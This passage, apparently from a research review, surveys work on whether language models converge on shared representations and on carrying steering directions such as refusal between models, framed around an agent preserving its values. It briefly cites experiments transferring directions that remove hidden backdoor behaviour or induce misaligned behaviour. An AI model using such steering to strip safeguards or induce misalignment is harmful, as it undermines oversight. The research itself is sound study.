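Much of this work builds on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), which proposed that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or anything else. The main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was stronger.

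Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures without being more alike. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models of different kinds still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were, and Gromov–Wasserstein matching relies on those distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall convergence, because it was applied to the best score over many layers. They consider the question open.

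*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more data. The models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. With few candidates, two models can agree on a neighbour simply because nothing closer is available. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the data, so the models do share broad categories, but they arrange the items within each category differently. Recent language models also no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks.

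Two models of the same kind agreed much better. Language models from different families ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and pairs of models of the same kind shared 35–62% of their nearest neighbours even with millions of candidates. Structural matching is therefore more promising for an agent that replaces one language model with another than for one that moves from text to images.

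Models with similar representations may still reason differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were most alike on problems where their reasoning failed, and the information common to those representations had little causal role in their answers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

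### Carrying behaviour from one language model to another

Some experiments come closer to transferring values because what they transfer changes how a model behaves. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *direction*, to a layer's output can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it refuse requests. Researchers call this *steering*. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues carried directions for refusal and for removing hidden "backdoor" behaviour between language models of up to 3 billion parameters, using maps trained on data from each task.

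In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters. (This is Marcus Armstrong, not Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about model splintering.) For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. They then used this map to carry over a direction for refusal and one for recognising correct answers. The table shows the average effect of the carried direction as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own direction. ARC is a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.

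| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise the figure from 54% to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the match was specific. Comparing against random directions matters because Marcus Armstrong and colleagues report that they changed behaviour about as much as the carried direction when Syed carried a direction for misaligned behaviour between model families in 2026. Similarly, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that in Agarwal's tests on 20 pairs of models, carried directions worked 71.0% of the time, compared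 with 65.7% for a baseline.

Here, the researchers ran every prompt through both models and used the paired examples to match them, so they never had to find the match from structure alone. Even *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), whose title describes reasoning "without training on paired data", uses 10 pairs to fit a linear map. An agent replacing its model can easily get such pairs by running the old and new models on the same observations, so for many agents it hardly matters whether structure alone would be enough.

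In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) restricted the map between language models to a rotation. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 shared words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions' effects on other words correlated at 0.78 with those of the target model's own directions, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map.

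They also rotated directions from four language models, including Pythia-12B from 2023, into Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model that reads both text and images. Adding the "elephant minus dog" direction to one half of a picture of two dogs could make the model report an elephant in that half only. Across 24 pairs of objects, such substitutions worked 92% of the time. A correspondence fitted on ordinary words can therefore still work between very different models.

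Transfer was much weaker for image classifiers that had never seen text. A carried direction had 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own direction, and about two thirds of that effect also applied to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than every closely related category in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. In the running example, "coma" and "frozen" are closely related categories, and the agent's decision depends on telling them apart.

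Recognising a concept may also transfer better than acting on it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. The transferred directions kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance ability to detect the concept, but only 44–93% of its steering effect. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. If the pattern holds, an agent could pass a test of whether it still recognises what it values, yet pursue it less reliably.

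### What a map does with cases it has not seen

Marcus Armstrong and colleagues also explain why the choice of prompts matters so much. A map can carry only those differences that vary in the data used to fit it. They measure this with a *coverage score* c between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure shrinks the parts of a direction along which the data hardly vary, and c is the fraction of the direction's length that remains. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

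sin θ ≤ κ · √(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the direction. The map fitted on ordinary questions had a score of 0.88 for refusal, which allows an angle of about 28 degrees even if κ is 1. Adding the task prompts raised the score to 0.995 and reduced the angle to about 6 degrees. In the experiments, refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 had 99% of the full effect on average, and those below 0.8 had 4%.

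This is a problem for rare cases. Suppose one person in 100,000 is frozen. A map can be right about 99.99% of people and still be wrong about every frozen one. If the data never distinguish coma from freezing, the map sends the difference between them to zero. The agent would then be indifferent between the two, for the same reason it was with the maximum-entropy coupling. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) similarly found that directions that make a model answer in a particular language tended to transfer better for common languages than for rare ones.

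The coverage score is useful because an agent can compute it without knowing the right answer in the new model. A low score would be a reason not to rely on the carried value. A high score is less conclusive, because the bound assumes that the models correspond linearly and that κ is not too large. Someone also has to know which situations to include in the data. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without proposed answers, and the direction for correct answers depends on how the model processes a question and a proposed answer together. Marcus Armstrong and colleagues conclude that convergence is better described as "agreement within the regions a map has seen".

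A more basic limitation is that the target models already had the behaviour being tested. The researchers excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts, too few for a useful comparison. A carried direction works by triggering a tendency that the target learned in its own training. An agent in an ontological crisis has no such tendency in its new model, so the transfer has to supply one.

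None of these studies transfers a utility function over possible worlds or checks whether an agent makes the same choices afterwards. Most compare how models represent texts or images, not what the models predict about the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that predict the effects of actions as "largely unexplored".

An agent built on language models could still improve its coverage before it meets a rare case by running both models on written descriptions of frozen people. These descriptions would help the map distinguish freezing from coma. But if the old model classifies every frozen person in them as dead, the map will carry over that judgement, however well it fits.
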